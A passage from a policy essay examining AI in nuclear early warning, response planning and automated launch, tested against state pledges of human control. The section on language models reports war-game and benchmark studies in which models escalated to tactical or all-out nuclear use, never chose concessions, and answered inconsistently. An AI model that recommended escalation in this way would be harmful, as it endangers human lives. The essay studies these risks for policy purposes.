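This statement describes present use, unlike most official remarks on the subject. But it doesn't identify the task or the data streams, which could carry warning data, intelligence for war plans, or maintenance records. The Space Force, not STRATCOM, runs the warning satellites. The commander of Space Command, which is responsible for missile warning, told Congress the same month that his command would "aggressively operationalize" AI (Whiting 2026, *Fiscal Year 2027 Priorities and Posture of United States Space Command*). That remark concerned the future and covered all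 of the command's work.

The public evidence shows new automation in service, a machine-learning filter that was due in 2025, and a plan for something more ambitious. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to fuse data from several sensors to reduce false alarms and confirm threats faster, but they present this as a reasonable assumption.

### The case for AI in warning

The amount of data is growing faster than crews can expand to handle it. Stengel pointed out that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, and the hundreds of planned satellites will add to their workload. An exhausted officer who has already dismissed many false tracks may well dismiss a real one.

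Speed is another reason to use AI in early warning. In April 2024 Iran fired more than 150 missiles at Israel within a few hours. According to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Force and Air Force Leaders Discuss Missile Defense Strategy*, General Schiess of the Space Force said that the American system had provided the necessary warning but "it wasn't good enough. There was latency in it." In a nuclear crisis, every minute saved in processing could go to the officers who assess the attack or to the president. Messmer thinks that AI could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation if it gave leaders more time.

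People can also become faster. *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026), a Space Force profile of an officer who led a satellite crew, reports that when Iran attacked again that October, the crew tracked nearly 200 missiles and cut its processing time by more than 38%. The profile credits lessons from the April attack and doesn't mention AI. A flattering article about a colleague is weak evidence for the exact figure, but it suggests that AI isn't the only way to save time.

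AI might also catch errors that people miss. Agahi suggests that a program could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or look for unusual patterns in sensor readings that indicate a broken instrument. The second method might have helped in 1980, when the reported number of missiles kept changing, but the program would have had to monitor the communication lines as well, because the sensors were working properly.

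### Rare events and missed attacks

The 80% reduction applies to false tracks, which crews already dismiss by the thousand and very few of which cause an emergency conference. The alarms that reached senior officers came from a test scenario in 1979 and a faulty chip in 1980, and a filter on satellite tracks would not have stopped either. Such a filter might have helped with Petrov's alarm, but only if its training data had included the kind of reflection that caused it, as seen from satellites that were then new. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI can reduce the crews' workload, but much weaker evidence that it would prevent a nuclear false alarm.

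Even for workload, an 80% cut would leave about 240 false tracks for every real event.

Critics of AI in warning usually object that there is too little data to train it. Falcone and colleagues wrote in 2023 that missile launches were infrequent, so developers would have to rely on simulations. For launches in general, this is no longer a strong objection. Whiting reports that American sensors detected and tracked over 6,000 missile launches in 2025 alone. (The Space Force's 2023 figures imply only about five real events a month, compared with 500 a month in 2025. Wars explain some of the increase, but the two sources probably count different things.)

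Data on nuclear attacks remains scarce because no country has ever launched nuclear missiles at another. A program can learn to recognize a rising missile from thousands of examples from Ukraine and the Middle East, but those examples don't show how a Russian first strike differs from a test, an accident or a strike on some other country.

New weapons create a related problem. Falcone and colleagues warn that a program trained too closely on known Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one. The Space Force's filter could make the same mistake, and its perfect record in the trial is less reassuring than it seems. Sodders does not say how many of the 100,000 tracks in the test were real, but if real ones were as rare as in daily operations, there were only about 80. A program that wrongly discarded 3% of real missiles would have about a one-in-eleven chance of keeping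 all 80.

In a large attack, a miss rate of 3% would hardly matter if the errors were random, because the program would still detect the other 97% of the missiles. It would matter a great deal if the program missed every missile of one new type. Shared errors, which can produce a false alarm, can also hide a real attack in this way.

If the warning system missed an attack, the United States could lose the chance to launch its silo missiles before they were hit, and leaders might not have time to reach safety. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of those missiles would probably survive a first strike anyway, and the submarines at sea would survive too. But if the president believed a false alarm, it could start a nuclear war. This suggests that designers should accept a slightly higher risk of missing an attack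 in exchange for fewer false alarms, though a military planner would fear that an enemy might learn how to exploit that higher risk.

A long record of correct output makes these failures harder to catch. A program's record in quiet times is almost no evidence of how it would perform in an attack. With the invented numbers above, a program that always reported "no attack" would be wrong about once in 2,700 years. Falcone and colleagues worry that officers who see only the final result, correct every day, will overestimate the program's accuracy.

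An enemy could also feed the system false data to hide missiles or make nonexistent ones appear. Falcone and colleagues propose reducing this danger by letting the president order a delayed strike, which the president could cancel if the warning proved false. They concede that an enemy might defeat this by faking convincing signals in several systems at once and then cutting communications. Software that combines every sensor's data would presumably make such an attack easier, because one successful intrusion could corrupt all the combined data.

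On balance, AI looks most useful when applied to only one of the two kinds of sensor. With the invented numbers, if AI removed 80% of the satellites' false alarms and left the radars unchanged, an alarm from both would be real about 99.8% of the time. A filter on infrared tracks, like the Space Force's, fits this pattern as long as officers can still see the tracks it marks as doubtful.

Software that merges all the sensor data into a single confidence score carries more risk, because officers could mistake one program's error for agreement between two sensors. The sensors were never fully independent, since NORAD's computers already handled data from all of them in 1979, but the officers that night could still telephone the sites. The combined picture would be much safer if crews kept the separate displays and the telephones, and used them before reporting high confidence.

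### How the pledges apply to warning

The verdicts differ according to what the software does.

| Act | US–China formula | Three-power formula | 2022 US Posture Review | Section 1638(b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program hides tracks it considers false | uncovered | arguable | arguable | uncovered |
| A program combines data from several sensors | arguable | arguable | arguable | uncovered |
| A program sets the grade of confidence | arguable | covered | covered | uncovered |

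The US–China formula covers warning only if "the decision" is read broadly, and even then it doesn't cover a hidden track. If a program had reported Petrov's five missiles directly to the Soviet leadership with a high confidence score, a leader who believed the report and ordered a launch would still have been in control of the decision on the narrow reading.

Section 1638 does not cover early warning. The three-power formula and the Posture Review do cover the parts of it that are critical to informing the president. The grade of confidence is critical on any sensible test, since it determines whether the White House gets a call at all. A program that set the grade by itself would therefore break both pledges. Whether they also cover filtering and combining data is arguable, because there is no agreed test of "critical".

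Whether China's white paper covers warning satellites is arguable at best. Russia's statement covers early warning, but requires only that human judgement play "a decisive role". Petrov's judgement plainly played such a role, but an officer who spends five seconds confirming the computer's conclusion might also qualify, since Russia hasn't explained what makes a role decisive.

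## Response options drafted by computer

A president who receives an accurate warning still has to choose from a list of responses, and can choose a good one only if the list includes one. Military staff write the list, mostly in peacetime, with the help of computer models. Newer software could also determine which plans reach the president, and few of the pledges clearly cover that step.

### How a target becomes an option

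After the president has set the aims, STRATCOM and the regional commands nominate, vet and select targets from among an adversary's facilities and forces. According to the Department of Defense, the Defense Intelligence Agency then assesses how well each target would withstand a nuclear explosion. Engineers model a bunker's structure, for example, and estimate how it would respond to weapons of different sizes. The result goes into a database as a "vulnerability number".

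Planners next choose an aim point, sometimes one that lets a single weapon damage several targets. They estimate the chance of success with two formulas:

probability of arrival = reliability × prelaunch survivability × probability of penetrating defences

damage expectancy = probability of arrival × probability of damage

Prelaunch survivability is the chance that an unlaunched weapon survives an enemy strike. The probability of damage assumes that the weapon has arrived and exploded.

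Suppose a silo missile works 90% of the time, has a 95% chance of surviving until launch, faces no defences, and has a 90% chance of doing the required damage if it arrives. Its damage expectancy, the product of these probabilities, is about 77%. If the president waits until the enemy's warheads have landed, the missile's chance of survival might fall to 20%, which would reduce its damage expectancy to about 16%. A program that ranked options by damage expectancy alone would put firing the silo missiles at once far above firing them later, even though nobody had programmed it to favour speed, and its ranking would not account for whether the attack was real.

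The planners then assemble weapons into packages and adjust the timing. They also look for ways to kill fewer civilians, such as using a smaller weapon, detonating it higher to avoid heavy fallout, or aiming away from the centre of the target.

In a crisis, advisers brief the president on a strike's chances of achieving its objectives and on its diplomatic, strategic, operational and legal implications. The handbook doesn't explain how staff reduce the full set of plans to the short list in the black book, who approves the omissions, or how planners would write new options during an attack. People already discard options on the president's behalf, by methods that outsiders can't examine, so comparing software with an ideal list of options would be unfair.

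### Where software could take over

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, lists conditions that make AI less risky in nuclear work, including low stakes, enough time for people to review the output, and a clear "ground truth" to check it against. He concludes that AI is better suited to optimization than to recommending courses of action, which often needs complex judgement.

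Judged by these conditions, estimating damage is one of the safer uses. Engineers already do it with computer models, and they could compare a new program's results with the old ones without time pressure. Selecting targets is safe enough in peacetime, when an analyst has time to look at the image behind each suggestion, but riskier in a crisis, when a program might propose a new target because a mobile launcher has moved.

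A prediction of the adversary's reply is much harder to check, because no country has ever answered a nuclear strike with nuclear weapons. The ranking of the options depends on that prediction, since a small strike is a very different choice if the other side will answer with a large one. Even a summary can change the advice by dropping a condition, for example by shortening "this should end the war if Moscow recognizes the strike as limited" to "this should end the war".

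It isn't clear how much of this any military intends to do. General Cotton told the Senate in March 2025 that STRATCOM would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making". Shanahan quotes him in an article that finds no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intends to put AI directly into its formal nuclear decision-making procedures. Both statements could be true if the software helps staff before the formal procedure begins, when they draft options. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball 2026) warns that commanders may receive "algorithm-generated menus of response options" that neglect more creative solutions. The warning concerns the future, since no state is publicly known to let AI draft its nuclear options.

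### Forty plans, three on the page

Suppose an attack is real and forty prepared plans fit the situation. A program scores all forty, discards thirty-seven and shows the president the other three, with a paragraph on the likely results of each. The president asks questions, freely picks the smallest of the three and gives the order. One of the discarded plans was smaller still, aimed only at the base that launched the attack, and this president would have preferred it.

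If the other thirty-seven plans had been near-copies of the three, cutting them would have saved time and done no harm. A human staff might also have left out the smaller plan, but a human planner would know what the staff had rejected and could tell a president who asked for something smaller. If the planners saw only the program's three plans, nobody on the call could say whether it had drafted a smaller one. The president could still refuse to strike or request a new option, though a new one may take hours or days.

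On the narrow reading, the US–China formula covers only the president's choice among the three options, and a human made that choice. The argument from inputs supports the broad reading, and is unusually strong here because a president can't check a plan they don't know exists. American doctrine counts against the broad reading because it treats planning as separate from decision-making, though cutting the list of options during the emergency conference might count as part of the decision.

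The three-power formula covers the menu if drafting it is an action "critical to informing" the decision. A government lawyer could object that information is about facts, while a menu is a set of proposals. The 2022 working paper gives this objection some support by referring to leaders' need to "gather information and consider courses of action", as if these were separate activities. But the president also learns from a menu what the forces can do. A president who sees three large strikes will reasonably, but in this case wrongly, conclude that no small one is ready. On the better reading, therefore, drafting a menu is informing.

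The computer's shortening of the list of response options is critical by the most sensible test, because a wrong cut could change the decision before anyone noticed, but not by the backup test, because staff could shorten the list by hand. Even if this step is critical, an officer who approves the finished page might supply the required human involvement, unless discarding the thirty-seven other options counts as a separate action.

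The paragraphs beside the three options are a simpler case. Their forecasts of damage and of the enemy's reply are plainly information, and the president has little else to go on. A program that wrote them with no human involved would therefore break the three-power formula.

| Act | US–China formula | Three-power formula | 2022 US Posture Review | Section 1638(b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program discards thirty-seven plans | arguable | arguable | arguable | uncovered |
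| A program writes the forecasts for the other three | arguable | covered | covered | uncovered |
| The leader picks one and gives the order | covered | covered | covered | arguable |

Lin is more critical of the pledges. He imagines a fully automated chain that runs from sensor data to a confident recommendation to the leader, and says it would technically satisfy a promise to keep a human "in the loop" or in "political control". He is right about Britain's promise of political control, because a prime minister who chooses from a menu of computer-drafted options is exercising it. He is too harsh on the Posture Review, which requires a human in the loop for the critical actions that inform the president as well as for the order. The weakness of that requirement is that an officer could meet it by approving the menu after a five-second glance.

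India's promise about "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" may cover a program that drafts response options, since rejecting a plan is arguably such a decision. Russia's "decisive role" for human judgement is easy to satisfy, since the leader's choice among the three options is decisive. China's promise about weapons systems probably doesn't cover planning software.

### How language models choose

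The best public evidence on how AI might rank nuclear options comes from experiments with large language models. These models can compare and summarize written plans, so they are obvious candidates for drafting a list of response options.

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play eight invented nations in war games that began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all the models were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation, sometimes to nuclear use. Those models are now several generations old.

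In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against each other and against copies of themselves in 21 simulated crises lasting 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose a step from a 30-step ladder that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced an intended move, which could be a bluff. In 95% of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, and 76% reached threats of a strategic strike. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose lesser steps, which the game's random "accident" rule raised to the maximum.

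Press reports emphasized the 95% figure, which is a share of games, not decisions. The rules of the game also partly explain it. The side that escalated further on a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap, and enough territory won the game. A player trying to win therefore had good reason to escalate, whether or not it would recommend escalation to a real government.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found far less nuclear use with a different design. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country the model was advising. The models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model picked one of five responses, from no escalation to nuclear use. They chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats were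 more common, and the share of answers with either a threat or use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

#### What might fall off the list

In the forty-plan case, the options that models don't choose matter more than the ones they do. Payne's ladder included eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game, even when losing. The mildest step they took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of their choices. If a program ranked real options in the same way, concessions would be among the thirty-seven plans left out.

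Jensen and colleagues came closer to testing whether models would add options to a list. They reran a sample of questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice and asked for an alternative. Models chose "None of the above" in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all topics, most alternatives combined existing options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, and only one included a nuclear element. This suggests that a model can propose restrained and fairly sensible options when asked, and that a fixed list can prevent those options from appearing.

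#### Whether the list would be the same twice

A president would presumably want the same facts to produce the same three plans. In the benchmark, all five runs of an escalation question gave the same answer only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers used a setting that leaves some randomness in the answers. A military could reduce that randomness, which would make the plans more consistent but not better. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often.

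The models' answers also depended on which country they advised. Averaged across the models, 31% of answers were nuclear when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States, in otherwise identical situations. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because real nuclear doctrines differ. But a program with the same tendency would probably rate a nuclear reply as more likely from North Korea than from other states, and a president reading the forecast couldn't tell whether it reflected good analysis or a stereotype.

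In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. The finding is still worrying for nuclear planning, because testers might approve a model after trials without deadlines and officers might then use it when missiles are fifteen minutes away.

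The language of the analysis can change the advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models the last move of a board game in which only their side had nuclear weapons, with 30 runs for each combination of model, scenario and language. When their side was winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to reason in English raised the launch rate to 93%, while adding one to reason in Japanese produced a rate of 37%. Five of the nine models launched in nearly every condition.

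The scenario was designed so that launching would win, the opponent couldn't retaliate, and the prompt mentioned no civilians. The launch rates are therefore weak evidence of what these models would advise in a real crisis. The differences between the rates are more informative, because the strategic situation stayed the same.

#### What the experiments leave out

No model in these experiments had to shorten a long list for a person who would then choose, as in the forty-plan case. Payne's models played national leaders, and those in the benchmark picked from a menu that researchers had written. A military would also configure and test its own system, which might behave quite differently from a commercial chatbot.

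Most of the experiments also lack a human comparison. Jensen and colleagues had no experts answer their questions, so we don't know whether a human staff would suggest nuclear threats more or less often than the models, which did so in 20% of answers. They cite an earlier war game between the United States and China, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. This is weak evidence that software would draft more warlike options than people do.

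### What people do with the menu

The European Leadership Network, a think tank in London, ran a crisis simulation with human participants, including former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. Pogrebna and Paul (2026) report in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* that each group played the same crisis three times. The first round had no disruptive technology, the second added deepfakes, AI-generated misinformation and cyber disruption, and the third also included AI warnings about points where bias might enter the discussion.

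Participants trusted the AI's output when it matched what they already thought and tended to set it aside when it didn't. Few groups described asking what the model's assumptions were or how they would spot an error. Some thought that a confident forecast of a low risk of war could tempt leaders into riskier strategies.

The report gives no statistics, and many of its findings are participants' opinions about what real leaders would do. Every group also played the rounds in the same order, so practice could explain some of the differences between rounds. If the pattern is real, it still offers less protection than it seems to, because a sceptical leader can reject a recommendation they dislike but can't choose a plan they were never shown.

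### The case for better planning tools

Some analysts think this attention is misplaced. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that militaries want AI for fast conventional wars with thousands of moving targets, while nuclear targets are large and mostly chosen in advance. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. It also argues that political leaders are too confident in their own judgement to follow a machine's advice against it.

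This argument is persuasive about launch authority but less so about menus of response options, because the president in the forty-plan case never knowingly defers to a machine. Planners also have to revise their plans when targets move, and this is slow enough in a crisis that they might well want help. The Chinese figure is useful evidence, but a military might not disclose its most secret projects.

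A more direct defence of the technology is that it could give leaders better choices. Peters (2026) argues in *AI in the nuclear fight?* that AI could help people "understand escalation pathways", though responsible governments can't leave the decision to a computer. Pogrebna and Paul also think well-designed tools could reveal hidden assumptions and suggest alternatives. If a program could prepare a one-weapon strike in minutes, with a small warhead and an aim point chosen to spare civilians, the president would no longer have to choose between a large prepared plan and a long wait. Lawyers and commanders would still need time to review the strike, unless planners had drafted and checked many such options in peacetime. Drafting them in peacetime would be the safest way to use the software, since it gives people the most time to find mistakes.

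Whether smaller options lead to more restraint depends on what leaders would have done without them. Suppose that in 100 crises, leaders would have ordered a large strike in ten and no strike in the other ninety. Adding a small option might turn six of the large strikes into small ones, but also lead to small strikes in ten crises where leaders would have held back. Large strikes would fall from ten to four, but total nuclear strikes would rise from ten to twenty. If more than about 38% of the sixteen small strikes grew into large ones, there would be more large strikes than before. Nobody knows the true percentage, and a program would need an estimate of it to decide where to place the small strike on the menu.

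## Authority given in advance, to officers or to machines

The president in the forty-plan case at least makes a choice during the crisis. A leader who fears that an attack will leave no time to order a reply, or will kill everyone who could order one, can make that choice beforehand.

Under pre-delegation, the leader authorizes officers in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated conditions, and the officers decide whether to do so. Under a standing order, the leader has already decided that the weapons will be used if the conditions hold, and an officer carries out the order when they do. In an automatic launch system, a machine checks the conditions and fires the weapons. An officer with delegated authority is free not to use the weapons, and an officer under a standing order can still disobey it, but a machine will hold fire only in circumstances its designers provided for.

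The bombing of Nagasaki was carried out under a standing order. In July 1945 a directive instructed General Carl Spaatz to drop the first atomic bomb on one of four cities as soon after about 3 August as the weather allowed, and to drop more "as soon as made ready". Knight-Boyle found that the Secretary of War and the Army chief of staff approved this directive, and that President Truman did not start the process that produced it. Nobody in Washington had to make another decision before the second bomb fell. Truman ordered a halt the next day, when a third bomb was about a week from being ready.

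In 1948, US policy gave the president the decision to use nuclear weapons, to make "when he considers such decision to be required". That wording doesn't prevent a president from deciding in advance.

### Eisenhower's instructions

In May 1957, President Eisenhower approved guidelines for authorizing the use of nuclear weapons in advance, and in late 1959 he approved detailed instructions for senior commanders. Kennedy left them in force, and Johnson approved nearly identical ones in March 1964, according to the National Security Archive, whose appeals led the government to release the main papers.

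The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, addressed to the head of Strategic Air Command, limited the authority to emergencies that left no time for "a specific decision" by the president or a successor. The authority lapsed as soon as the commander could reach either of them.

A commander's freedom to use nuclear weapons depended on the target. Senior commanders could use them without consulting anyone against bombers on their way to the United States or submarines about to fire at it. Eisenhower thought this "a very much less serious matter", because the explosions would happen far from cities. If Soviet strategic forces attacked, a commander had to make every effort to consult the president, short of risking the command's survival. The head of Strategic Air Command had instructions, close to a standing order, to strike the Soviet Union if the United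 States had been attacked and nobody could reach the president. Commanders whose forces were attacked overseas could hit the attackers, but not Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack.

The instructions relied on the officers' judgement. Each commander had to make sure nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation". According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, the Atlantic commander also had to warn the crews of manned retaliatory forces that they might be recalled before reaching their targets. Eisenhower worried that commanders would pass the authority further down, and wanted none to do so without specific presidential approval.

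The public did not know about this authority. When Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, raised the subject in the 1964 campaign, Johnson denied that any such authority existed. His national security adviser suggested a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson never corrected the record. A president's public account of who controls nuclear weapons may therefore not match the actual instructions.

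Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances, according to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025). It is not publicly known whether any of these arrangements survive. General Robert Kehler, a former head of STRATCOM, testified in 2017 that only the president can order nuclear use and that "Nothing happens automatically" (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 2019).

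### Britain's letters of last resort

A new British prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each missile submarine. Each letter goes into a safe on board, and the commander opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government in London. Officials destroy the letters unread when the prime minister leaves office.

The historian Peter Hennessy, who has interviewed people involved, describes four likely instructions: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or put the submarine under an ally's command. An instruction to retaliate is a standing order, while "use your own judgement" is pre-delegation. Outsiders can't tell which instruction Britain has in force at any given time.

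The commander also has to judge whether the government is really gone, and can take days to do so. One reported check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union responded to the same fear with a more automated system, called Perimeter or "Dead Hand". *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it worked. Once someone had activated it, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If there was none, it treated the leaders as dead and transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

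People had to act at both ends of the process, although popular accounts often call this system a doomsday machine. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) recounts that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. In the version that entered service in January 1985, officers in the bunker would launch special rockets, which would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles. One veteran told Hoffman that an officer in the bunker might well refuse because he saw no point in destroying the other half of the world.

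In Perimeter, a machine determined whether a nuclear war had begun and whether the government still existed, and the officers in the bunker would have had few ways to check either conclusion. It is unclear whether the officers had real discretion or only an order to fire, so Perimeter could count as pre-delegation or as a standing order. It was not an automatic launch system, but replacing the officers with a relay would have made it one. Schwartz and Horowitz think it may still be active in some form.

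### North Korea's law

In September 2022 North Korea adopted a law giving Kim Jong Un sole authority over the use of its nuclear forces. Under the same law, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" if an attack by hostile forces puts the command system "in danger". The strike would follow an "operation plan decided in advance", according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*. The association interprets the clause as a warning that killing Kim would not prevent retaliation.

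The word "automatically" could describe any of the three arrangements. The analyst Ankit Panda, quoted in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*, thought the wording might mean that a senior official would authorize strikes if Kim were dead. It could also mean that officers already have their orders, or that a machine would launch the weapons. A machine launch seems the least likely, because outsiders know of no North Korean sensor network that could support it.

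The condition in North Korea's clause is more worrying than the adverb, because danger to the command system is enough to meet it. A conventional air raid could satisfy it while Kim was alive and reachable. Perimeter, by contrast, required actual nuclear explosions and a dead communications link, and Eisenhower's instructions for retaliation required an attack that had "in fact occurred". North Korea amended its constitution in March 2026, and Cole (2026) reports in *North Korea drops new constitution* that the changes strengthen Kim's authority over the nuclear forces. This makes it more important to know who would act if Kim could not.

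### The argument from advance decision

North Korea has made no pledge of human control, but a state that has made one could also build an automatic launch system and claim to have kept its promise. The argument would go like this:

1. A human leader chose the conditions for launch.
2. The machine only checks whether those conditions hold, and acts on the result.
3. Whoever chooses the conditions for an act decides on the act.
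4. So a human decided to use the nuclear weapons.

People accept this reasoning elsewhere. For example, someone who writes a will decides who gets the house, even though other people transfer it after the writer dies.

The first premise is only partly true. A leader might approve a condition such as "a nuclear attack on our territory", but no sensor detects an attack directly. Engineers have to translate the phrase into thresholds for ground shaking, radiation and minutes without a signal. The leader will probably never see those thresholds, and if the system uses machine learning, perhaps nobody could state them. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that machine learning could lead to errors that would be less likely in a system with hand-written rules, such as Perimeter.

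The human who chose the conditions may also have left office long ago, and a machine would keep applying them until somebody changed them. Britain avoids this problem because each prime minister writes new letters.

The second premise fits a simple rule, such as launching when three instruments pass set levels, but not a condition like "in danger", which calls for judgement. A program that has to work out whether an attack is real is doing attack assessment, so although the leader set the condition, the program determines whether it has been met.

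The third premise fails because someone can decide on a rule without deciding on each case that falls under it. Suppose a homeowner ties a shotgun to the door handle to stop burglars, and it kills a firefighter. The homeowner chose the condition and is responsible for the death, but never decided to shoot a firefighter. Likewise, a leader who sets up an automatic launch system is to blame for whatever it does, but may have had no control over a particular launch.

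#### Can the leader foresee the case?

Setting a launch rule in advance would be as good as deciding each case as it arises if the leader could foresee every case, but the Soviet false alarm of September 1983 shows how hard that is. If Soviet leaders had set a machine to launch whenever satellites reported missiles with the highest reliability rating, it would have launched that night when they would not have wanted it to. A careful designer might have written Petrov's reasons for doubt into the rule, but the next false alarm would probably have been unusual in a different way.

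Suppose, to use an invented figure, that faults satisfy the launch conditions on one day in 100,000. A system that stays on for 30 years then has about a 10% chance of launching by mistake. An officer who catches nine out of ten false triggers reduces that chance to about 1%. If leaders switch the system on only for 20 days of crisis, the chance is about 0.02%, even without an officer.

Perimeter's designers seem to have wanted both safeguards, an activation step and an officer. The last figure is too optimistic because cable failures, explosions and enemy interference with the sensors are all more likely in a crisis. If false triggers were 100 times as common on crisis days, the chance would be about 2%.

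#### Can the leader revoke the order?

If a leader is watching events, knows that the machine is about to launch and can still cancel, that is close to deciding on the spot. Truman could cancel the standing order of 1945 because he was alive and in touch with his forces, and had days between bombs. But leaders want automatic retaliation mainly for a war in which they are dead or cut off, and then nobody can cancel the launch.

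Eisenhower's instructions covered the same situation, but left the final step to officers. An officer can notice that events do not match what the president had in mind, wait a few more minutes, or try another telephone. Officers may not do so in practice, since frightened officers make mistakes too and a commander might be too eager to fire. But their ability to do so gives a standing order some human control at the moment of use, which a machine acting on fixed conditions lacks.

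### "Human", "political" and "by the President"

The pledges differ on which human they require. The US–China formula and the three-power formula refer only to humans, so control by any officer would satisfy them. Giving launch authority to every submarine captain might be a very bad idea, but Biden or Xi could do it without breaking the promise they made in Lima, because the decision would not pass to a machine.

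The British phrase "political control" is more demanding. At the Senate hearing in 2017, the committee's chairman, Bob Corker, said that nuclear weapons must be under political control, and that this is why "no general or admiral or Defense Secretary" can order their use. By that standard, a submarine commander who opens the safe and finds the instruction "use your own judgement" is not exercising political control. A letter that orders retaliation is easier to defend as political control, because an elected leader made the choice.

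But if the defence holds and a dead prime minister's letter counts as political control, a computer program the prime minister left behind might count too. To explain the difference, Britain would have to rely on the word "human" and on the commander who reads the letter.

The Posture Review and section 1638 both refer to decisions by the president. The 1950s documents support two answers to whether a commander using delegated authority is carrying out such a decision. Under the National Security Council's *NSC 5602/1 Basic National Security Policy* (1956), any authorization given in advance "will be determined by the President", which makes the delegation a presidential decision. The Joint Chiefs' memorandum, however, applies only when there is no time for "a specific decision" by the president. The Joint Chiefs evidently thought that the president had made a general decision and that the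 commander would make the specific one.

### Automated threats

Leaders might want an automatic launch system even if they expect to survive. It is hard to make a believable threat against a nuclear-armed country because both sides know that carrying it out could be suicidal. Thomas Schelling, the economist who developed much of the theory of nuclear bargaining, compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel has a good chance of winning. Schwartz and Horowitz reason that handing the launch to a computer could work the same way, since the prospect of retaliation would not stop a computer from launching unless someone programmed it to take the damage into account.

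They tested this with a story set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version, Putin keeps the final decision. In the other, Russia's AI will launch automatically if its warning systems detect NATO launching missiles or deploying strike aircraft, and British and American intelligence confirm that the system is on.

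The researchers asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, whether Britain should cross it anyway, and how likely a launch by mistake was. In the first study, each person saw one version. The second and third studies dropped the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, which weakened the contrast between the versions. The members of Parliament saw both versions in random order.

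| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | yes, by 12.3 points | yes | no clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Did it make people less willing to cross the line? | yes | no clear difference | yes, by about 9 points |
| Did it make an accident seem more likely? | yes, by over 13 points | yes | no clear difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

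In the first study, 20% of people strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when it wasn't. Between 42% and 47% still supported crossing it. Automation did not significantly increase support for military spending or opposition to nuclear disarmament, though the researchers had expected it to increase both, to Russia's disadvantage.

Oddly, automation made members of Parliament more willing to back down without making them think a nuclear strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians felt less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer, or that they could more easily explain a retreat to voters by citing an unprecedented threat. Either could be true, but nine percentage points in a group of 117 is only about ten people, and most of the effect came from making the nuclear threat explicit. Compared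 with a vague warning, an explicit threat under Putin's control moved the politicians 0.39 points towards backing down on a seven-point scale, and automation added 0.18.

Participants were also told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. A real government would have to wonder whether Putin was bluffing or had a hidden off switch, and convincing it that the threat was real may be the hardest part of making one. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that even uncertainty could help the side making the threat, but the experiments did not test that.

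#### For and against

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have made the older, defensive case since 2019. They argue that the United States may need its own "dead hand" because faster and stealthier weapons could destroy the command system before anyone gave an order. An enemy has less reason to kill the leaders if doing so won't prevent retaliation. A leader who trusted the system could also wait out a doubtful warning instead of launching at once. This is a serious argument, but submarines with sealed letters offer much the same benefits and still require a person to launch the weapons.

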